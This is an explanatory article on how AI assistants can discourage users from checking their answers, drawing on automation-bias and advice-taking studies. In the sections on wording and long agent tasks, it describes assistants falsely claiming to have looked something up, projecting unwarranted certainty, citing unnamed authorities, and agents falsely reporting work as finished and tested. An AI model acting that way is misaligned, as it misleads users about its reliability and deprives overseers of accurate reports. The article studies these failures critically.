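# AI assistants that discourage users from checking their answers

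## What it means for an assistant to discourage checking

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its wrong answers often read much like its right ones, so users have to decide which answers to check before acting on them. The assistant's wording and behavior affect that decision. Users may see no point in checking an answer that sounds certain, or may feel rude doubting an assistant that has a warm tone.

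Suppose a user asks when applications for a city permit close. One assistant replies, "Applications close Friday. The city's official notice confirms it, so you're all set." Another replies, "I believe applications close Friday, but that was last year's date and it may have moved. The current date is at the top of the city's permit page, and here is the link." Both give the same date, and both could be wrong. The first reply mentions a notice without showing it and implies that the user has no need to check. The second explains why the date may be out of date and links to the page where the user can check it. The case is adapted from an example in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which calls the bare mention of an official notice a "verification signifier", meaning words that suggest authority without showing the evidence.

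### Terms

Checking, or verification, means that a user tests an answer against something else, such as a source, a calculation, a test run, another person or another system. An assistant discourages checking when it makes a user less likely to check than the answer's chance of error warrants. It invites checking when it tells the user what is worth checking and makes the check easier. An inspectable source is a link, document or record that the user can open, such as the permit page in the second reply, but not a phrase such as "studies show".

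Scrutiny is narrower than checking. It means visibly asking for support for an answer or disputing it, such as "Where does it say that?" or "The notice says Monday". Biswas and Lin count such acts in chat logs, but the logs do not record whether a user checked an answer by clicking a link or searching elsewhere.

Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information, can lead to overreliance. Trust is an attitude, and a person can trust an assistant without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked them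 (a correlation of 0.01). Each measure was a single survey question and most respondents were students, so the survey could have missed a weak link. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research that found trust does predict reliance. Even so, a survey showing that people trust an assistant is poor evidence about whether they check its answers.

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and its accuracy. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated assistant gives at 80% confidence are right. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

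### How assistants learn from human preferences

Developers first train a model to predict text across a very large collection of documents. To turn it into an assistant, they ask people to compare replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer. Further training adjusts the assistant to raise this predicted score, called the reward. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers combine it with other rewards, such as automatic tests of whether code runs. The preference model learns what raters liked, which matches what is true only as far as the raters could tell. A rater who does not look up the permit date may well prefer the reply that sounds sure of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible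 AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which raters often preferred confident-sounding replies whether or not they were correct.

### When a check is worth making

A simple model helps in sorting out what different replies do to a user. The user checks when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance of error, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

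In the permit case, suppose a missed deadline costs $200 and checking the city's website takes $5 worth of the user's time. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that the date is wrong, and the website would reveal a wrong date 80% of the time. The expected benefit of checking is 0.10 × 0.8 × $200, or $16, which is more than $5, so the user checks.

Now let a confident tone cut the believed chance of error to 2%. The benefit appears to be 0.02 × 0.8 × 200, or $3.20, and the user does not check. The date is no more reliable than before, though. With the true chance of error still at 10%, the user faces an expected loss of $20. Checking would have brought this down to $9: $5 for the check itself and $4 for the errors it would miss. The tone has cost the user $11 on average. (The sums assume that an error caught in time costs nothing more, and that a check never leads the user to throw out a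 right answer.)

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the same rule for chains of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps and pass results along. A more thorough check is worthwhile when the extra resources it uses are worth no more than the loss, times the probability that the error came from an earlier step, times the gain in detection. Even a perfect check therefore has limited value if it is aimed at the wrong place, because it catches only the errors that a step inherits and none that the step itself introduces. The permit user is in a similar position if the date is right but the permit is the wrong one.

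Few people do this arithmetic, but there is evidence that they respond to c and L. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had participants solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check, which lowers c, and when a correct answer earned more money, which raises L. Each maze had one right answer, and participants knew what it was worth to them, which is often not the case with everyday questions.

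Selective checking was also common in two surveys. Among respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% checked chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and only 14 always did. High stakes prompted 38.9% to double-check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verified answers and about half said they did so selectively. One participant described checking more when a wrong answer would matter more, when their own knowledge helped less in judging it, and when the answer looked less logical. The surveys differ widely on how many people always check, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports.

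### How a reply can change the decision

An assistant can discourage checking by affecting any of the four terms, or by keeping the user from weighing them at all. For each threshold below, one term changes and the other three stay as they were in the permit example.

| What changes | What the assistant might say or do | When the permit user stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of error (p) | Sound certain without grounds, cite a notice without a link, or falsely report having looked it up | p falls from 10% to about 3% |
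| Believed chance that a check finds an error (q) | "You won't find anything more recent than this" | q falls from 0.8 to 0.25 |
| Believed loss (L) | "They never enforce the deadline anyway" | L falls from $200 to $62.50 |
| Cost of checking (c) | Leave out the link, bury the date in a long answer, or treat a question as an insult | c rises from $5 to $16 |
| Whether the question arises | Move straight on to drafting the application | The user never makes the comparison |

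Several small changes can have the same effect as one large one. If the user comes to believe that the chance of error is 6%, that the loss would be about $150, and that checking would be $8 of trouble, the benefit of checking is $7.20 and the user skips it. No single sentence in such a reply has to look objectionable. Some behaviours also change more than one term. For example, a false report of having checked lowers p, and it also lowers q if the user concludes that another look would find nothing new.

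Asking "are you sure?" can feel ungracious when an assistant has been kind and encouraging, and a curt or wounded reply makes the next question harder to ask. The burden of checking, c, should therefore include this embarrassment as well as the user's time.

The last row is the hardest to fit into the model, because a user who never thinks of checking has not compared anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on earlier work describing how a single authoritative answer, an agreeable tone and a smooth exchange remove the friction that independent judgement needs. Fluent text can have a similar effect. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy.

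A skipped check can also make the next one less likely. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates users who choose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI's answer and verifying it. They learn how good an answer was only if they verify it, and otherwise receive a noisier signal that tends to overstate its quality. This is an assumption of the simulation, but it is plausible, because someone who never looks up the date may not learn that it was wrong until the fee arrives, and many wrong answers have no consequence that would reveal the error.

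### Silence, intent and justified reassurance

An assistant can fail to invite a check without deterring one. If it answers only "Friday", it gives no link, but it does not claim authority or make the user feel foolish for asking. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Ibrahim and colleagues report that people take plain statements without a marker of doubt as confident. A bare "Friday" may therefore deter checking if the assistant is often wrong about dates. Whether it does depends on whether the user checks less than they would if they knew how often such answers are wrong.

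An assistant can deter checking without having a motive to avoid scrutiny, because deterrence is defined by its effects. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. An assistant could acquire a habit of false certainty this way. Attempts to encourage checking can also fall short. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI products tell users to "double-check" for mistakes but give them almost none of the mechanisms they would need to do so. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is meant to invite checking, but it doesn't tell the user that the permit date is what to look up.

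Some reassurance is justified. If the true chance of a wrong date were 2% rather than 10%, a $5 check would be worth only $3.20 to the user, and the same confident reply would save them $1.80 on average by preventing the check, instead of harming them. Unnecessary doubt also does harm, and *The Decision to Verify* describes underreliance as potentially as harmful as overreliance.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. When it answers, the assistant has only its own estimate of whether it is right, so it needs to be well calibrated to know when confidence is safe. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and give more explicit warnings as the doubt and the stakes grow.

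One of its worked examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the assistant may simply state it. The assistant has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it is not sure and recommend a dedicated tool. The two questions look alike to a user who does not know which strings are common, so the difference in tone gives them useful information.

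### Better models and longer tasks

As models improve, their answers are less likely to be wrong, so fewer are worth checking. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time on the same task. Following the AI is sensible there, even when it turns out to be wrong. Biswas makes the same point formally, showing that a user with accurate beliefs who always makes the best available choice will still accept some wrong answers. Counting accepted errors therefore overstates how badly people check. A fair measure has to be based on whether people checked the answers that needed checking.

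Fewer human checks can even coincide with better results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, and that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but it suggests that much manual approval had become habitual and involved little checking.

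Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems become more capable, their errors also become harder to detect because the output is more convincing. In the model, q falls along with p. A user's unaided check is then worth less for two reasons, and a quick look would miss the errors that remain. Telling users to look harder will not help much, but pointing them to the doubtful step or giving them a test to run might.

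Long agent tasks raise the other two terms, L and c. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that people could verify the output of the first widely adopted uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. Agents now work for longer and on more consequential tasks, which raises L. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files and unauthorised payments among the possible results. Agents also produce more intermediate steps than anyone can meaningfully review, which raises c. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human review effort as growing in proportion to task size wherever software cannot check the output.

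If L and c both rise a hundredfold, the user in the permit example should make the same decision as before, but being talked out of the check now costs $1,100 on average instead of $11. If c rises faster than L, skipping the check can become the reasonable choice even though far more is at risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as making this kind of trade-off. It gives the example of Stripe, the payments company, whose agents propose more than 1,300 code changes a week. The number of people authorised to accept those changes does not grow to match.

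Users can also stop using the assistant for that task. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), one participant had stopped using AI to find research papers because sifting out the fabricated ones took as long as finding real ones. Others change how they supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. If an agent falsely reports that its work is finished and tested, users lose the cue to interrupt it when checking takes the most effort.

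## What automation bias studies show about checking

People often accept automated advice without checking it, even when nothing in its wording discourages them from checking. Psychologists measured this in flight simulators in the 1990s, and later researchers found it among radiologists, dermatologists and chatbot users. An assistant that sounds falsely certain, or makes users feel rude for questioning it, is therefore discouraging people who already check little.

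### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or announcement from the system. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, takes these definitions from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. The permit user from the earlier example makes a commission error by relying on a wrong date. The user would make an omission error if the assistant left a document off its list of what to send and the user never opened the city's own list.

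In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) counted the errors participants made while flying a simulated aircraft. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and suggested what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers took part and half of them flew with the computer. The volunteers who had only their instruments did better.

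People also miss events without automation, so a missed event does not prove that the aid caused the miss. *Automation*, a related report, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to the aid and not to a general tendency toward complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error, so removing such aids is not an obvious remedy.

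Omission errors are harder to prevent by checking. A user who doubts a date can look it up, but nothing on the screen shows that a list is missing a document. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that compared two-person crews with people flying alone, teaching participants about automation bias likewise reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

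### Attention and reliable systems

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these errors as a result of people's limited attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to a system that usually works and more to whatever needs doing by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists conditions that fit this account. Clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

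Much of this behaviour is reasonable. In the model of checking used earlier, a good record lowers p, the believed chance of error, and a busy shift raises c, the burden of checking, because looking at one thing means not looking at another. This becomes a problem when the system handles an unusual case, because its record is then a poor guide to its chance of error and the person has already stopped looking.

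In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research that found similar errors in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnoses of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. Such software prints a short finding without reassuring clinicians or praising their judgement, so conversation can't explain why they accepted its errors.

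### Film questions with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Only some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the model's advice would almost always be wrong.

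Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Giving that answer is different from checking, but both begin with noticing that one may not know.

| Experiment | How the advice arrived | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request, from the live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310 people) | On request, from saved answers | No | 44% | 3% |
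| 2 (812 people) | On request, from saved answers | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | On request, from saved answers | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the set. Experiment 2 had a much lower starting point, possibly because having to rate their confidence after each question encouraged participants to guess. In Experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside the question, much as AI summaries now do above search results. The effect was about as large as in the other experiments.

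With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, so some participants must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Yet in Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, people with AI were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 without stakes, compared with 29.6 for people working alone.

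In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. Based on the averages from Experiment 2, participants lost about 6.4 cents a question with AI and about 1.3 cents without it, so both groups would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

These figures are not estimates of the harm that AI advice does in ordinary use. It is sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right, but the researchers designed the questions so that this one could not usually be right. Some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right about the same films, although every model the researchers tried failed on the hardest question. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually correct.

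### "Cognitive surrender" on reasoning problems

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested for "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people a mix of right and wrong advice on problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

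In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

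The 79.8% figure overstates how often bad advice changed someone's answer, because people working alone also got more than half of the problems wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the tempting one. The drop in accuracy is a better measure, and it was about 14 points across all problems with a faulty assistant, including those where the participant never opened the chat. If the assistant had no effect on those problems, accuracy fell by about 27 points where people did consult it, a large drop for problems that most adults could check with simple arithmetic.

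Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from their three experiments, which had 1,372 participants. When participants consulted an assistant that was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. The 73.2% is lower than the 79.8% partly because it includes people who were paid for right answers and got feedback after each answer.

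"Surrender" is an inference here, so a participant who tried to check the answer by working through the bat-and-ball problem, but made the usual mistake, still counts as having surrendered. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0% in the first experiment, and participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Physicians given faulty advice

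*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

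Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

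Every physician in the trial had access to AI recommendations, so the result compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Part of the gap may exist because the group shown errors missed out on correct advice, rather than because the errors misled them. Everyone had also taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course was not enough, but not whether it helped.

Dermatologists in another experiment had to look at the evidence before giving a final answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right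 answers to wrong ones.

In 48 instances, a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 instances where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so the misleading instances may have been harder. Still, the physicians in those 23 instances had checked the AI's answer by reading the source, which seemed to confirm the error. In the model's terms, q was low because this check had little chance of exposing the mistake.

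### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

These experiments all measure decisions within a single task, whereas Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab. Participants judged whether headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them toward the correct verdict in up to nine rounds of conversation per item.

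Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* adds that about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes while their performance declined. The researchers classed a fifth of them as shifting from self-reliance to passive acceptance.

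If the decline is real, relying on an assistant now makes a user's own checks worse later, but the evidence is fairly weak. The study compared participants' scores with their own earlier ones, and each unaided test had only four new items, so fatigue, boredom or a harder set of images could account for some of the fall. The researchers had also removed beforehand the six items, out of 55, that the system misjudged. That made the chatbot unusually safe to rely on and gave participants little opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

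One participant remembered the chatbots stressing "that you must check across multiple sources" but said they taught little about examining the images themselves. Valdemar Danry, who co-led the study, told MIT News that systems build the skill better by asking guiding questions than by giving direct answers, though the questions take more time and effort.

### What changes how much people check

Accountability seems to help when people feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots of aircraft with electronic displays, it made no significant difference to performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors,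 but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which people report how often they check.

In the three film experiments that offered payment, it modestly raised accuracy among people with AI, from 7–11% to 14–17%. Where participants could choose whether to see the advice, those offered payment also asked for it less often. But because almost all of the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether payment improved participants' judgement or just made them more distrustful in general.

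In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rejected wrong advice more often when they were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told after each problem whether they had got it right. The rejection rate rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment with feedback, and the feedback may account for much of the improvement. Outside a laboratory, users seldom learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

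Time pressure made people less able to correct the assistant. In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds for each problem followed wrong advice about as often as those with no limit (72.3% and 74.6%). But in the pooled results, people under time pressure replaced 6.2% of the assistant's wrong answers with the right one, about 12 percentage points less than people with no limit. Working out the right answer takes longer than rejecting a wrong one.

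Expertise offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

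Other comparisons of doctors with laypeople are mixed. DHInsights, a trade publication on digital health, reports experiments in which doctors were no better than laypeople at identifying an AI's classification errors. In research that Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes, physicians used AI explanations to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. Yet physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement also became more deferential. (Cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, tries to prevent this.)

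Pyae's survey found no detectable link between trust in chatbots and how often people said they double-checked. Shaw and Nave observed what people did, and in their first experiment each standard deviation of extra trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. However, they measured trust after the problems, so using the assistant may have affected participants' reported trust. Participants who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers.

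### What these studies cannot show

Most of these experiments vary whether advice is present or whether it is correct, and few vary how the advice is worded. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a short explanation whether it was right or wrong, and presented its wrong answers confidently. No group received the same wrong answers in tentative wording, so the results don't show whether the confident wording made participants more likely to follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

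The film experiments leave the same gap. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made it feel less risky to commit, or because fluent text suppressed the doubt that would otherwise have made them pause. An assistant's wording could probably do more to correct misplaced trust or restore doubt than to counter the effect of having an answer available.

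Few of the experiments observed how participants checked answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, which ruled out many of the checks people make in daily life. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have skipped the check, done it badly or consulted a misleading source, and each problem needs a different remedy.

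The advice in these studies was also wrong far more often than usual. It was wrong almost every time in the film experiments, half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and for 30% of the later mammograms. When errors are rarer, fewer answers need checking, but the attention account predicts that people will also miss a larger share of the errors. The percentages in these studies therefore do not apply to an assistant that is wrong once in 50 answers.

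Finally, some of these tasks leave little room to measure deterrence. If only 1% to 3% of answers are "I don't know" when the screen shows plain advice, a more confident tone can hardly lower that figure, while wording that invites doubt could raise it considerably. A fair test of wording needs a task in which a reasonable number of people already check. It also has to change only how the assistant talks, keeping the answers and their accuracy the same, as some comparisons of warm and neutral chatbots try to do.

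## Confident wording and claims of authority

A user who reads "Applications close Friday" often has only that sentence to judge the date by, so its confident wording can easily make them think an error is less likely.

The simplest case is an unhedged statement, which users take as confident. False precision adds to the effect. If an assistant says that a city's permit office approves 87.4% of applications within 11 days, the user assumes that somebody counted, even if the city has never published such a figure. A long explanation can persuade because it is coherent, so a user may accept a permit deadline without checking it if the assistant's account of how the city staggers its deadlines makes sense. An appeal to unnamed authority, such as "permit specialists confirm this", suggests that someone better qualified has already checked, but omits the name the user would need to verify that.

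### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

Internal confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the reply, as a number or a phrase such as "I think". Perceived confidence is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

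How often the assistant gives an answer, how confident it says it is, and how confident the user becomes can all differ. Suppose the assistant would answer "Friday" in six attempts out of ten. It tells the user there is an 85% chance that Friday is right and adds three paragraphs about how the city sets its deadlines, and the user ends up 98% sure. The last column below shows what a check would seem to be worth in each case, with $200 at stake and an 80% chance that the city's website would reveal a wrong date.

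| Kind of confidence | Where it shows | Permit example | Apparent value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model's probabilities or repeated answers | 60% | $64.00 |
| Stated | The words or numbers in the reply | 85% | $24.00 |
| Perceived | The reader's own estimate | 98% | $3.20 |

The user skips the check because it costs $5, although the stated figure would have justified it. If the date is right only 60% of the time, skipping the check costs the user $59 on average. A model's internal confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model can give the same wrong date ten times out of ten.

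### Long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. In the experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now well behind the best models.

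When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations told the right answer from the wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A second experiment varied whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and how much explanation it gave. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the stated confidence. Participants were more confident in an answer when the model said it was surer, and also when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

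Steyvers and colleagues attribute the effect of length to superficial reading. They also offer a possible reason why explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. Once a model has written an answer, it continues with text that fits the answer, so even an answer with a probability of only 46% can get an explanation that expresses no doubt.

When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates followed accuracy more closely. But the researchers selected these ratings afterwards, so no participant used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most had no specialist knowledge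 to check the model's answer against, so doubting it was of limited use.

A detailed reply can also look complete when it is not. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them advice from ChatGPT after removing a key step. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. In a second study, which randomly assigned who saw advice, seeing it raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves. The comparison group saw no advice, so the study does not show how much of this increase was due to the advice's length.

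### Exact figures

A stated percentage can be a worse guide to a model's accuracy than a word like "probably", even though the percentage looks more informative. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They compared each model's accuracy with its internal probabilities, its consistency over ten attempts, its hedging phrases and the percentages it stated. The internal probabilities matched accuracy best, and the stated percentages worst.

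The confidence percentages that models gave tended to be multiples of five, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Some were below 25%, even though a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A figure like 75% may therefore reflect how people usually write percentages more than any estimate the model has made.

Readers know that hedging phrases are vague. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence each phrase conveyed, the ranges for English phrases averaged about 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers thought high-certainty phrases in their language conveyed less confidence than speakers of the other six languages thought theirs did.

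The study did not observe whether readers act differently on "87%" than on "probably". It also concerned figures for the model's own confidence, not invented statistics about the world such as the permit approval rate. False precision plausibly reduces checking, but these results do not establish that it does.

### Unnamed experts and research

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about 19 written mental health cases. Replies about therapy rarely named a regulator or a body that issues guidelines, though 47% described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard". Replies about medication cited the US Food and Drug Administration 30% of the time, which at least gives the user a name to search for.

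The researchers wrote each case three ways, as if a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient were asking. Britain's guideline body NICE and the abbreviation APA, used by the American Psychiatric Association, each appeared in 7% of replies to clinicians but under 1% of replies to patients and caregivers. Patients and caregivers therefore got fewer names to look up, though they were the least equipped to judge the advice.

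"Evidence-based" may well be accurate in most of these replies, but a patient can't tell without finding the evidence, and the phrase gives no starting point. Researchers can compare how often such phrases and links appear in real conversations. Flathers and colleagues studied what models wrote, not how people reacted, so the effect of these phrases on whether people check answers is still an inference.

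### What expressions of doubt do

An early experiment isolated the effect of wording by keeping the answers the same. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

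| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |

In the first two rows, first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference and impersonal ones did not. This may be because participants more often took an impersonal hedge to mean that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. They were more likely to take a first-person hedge as a sign of the system's limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% for an impersonal hedge).

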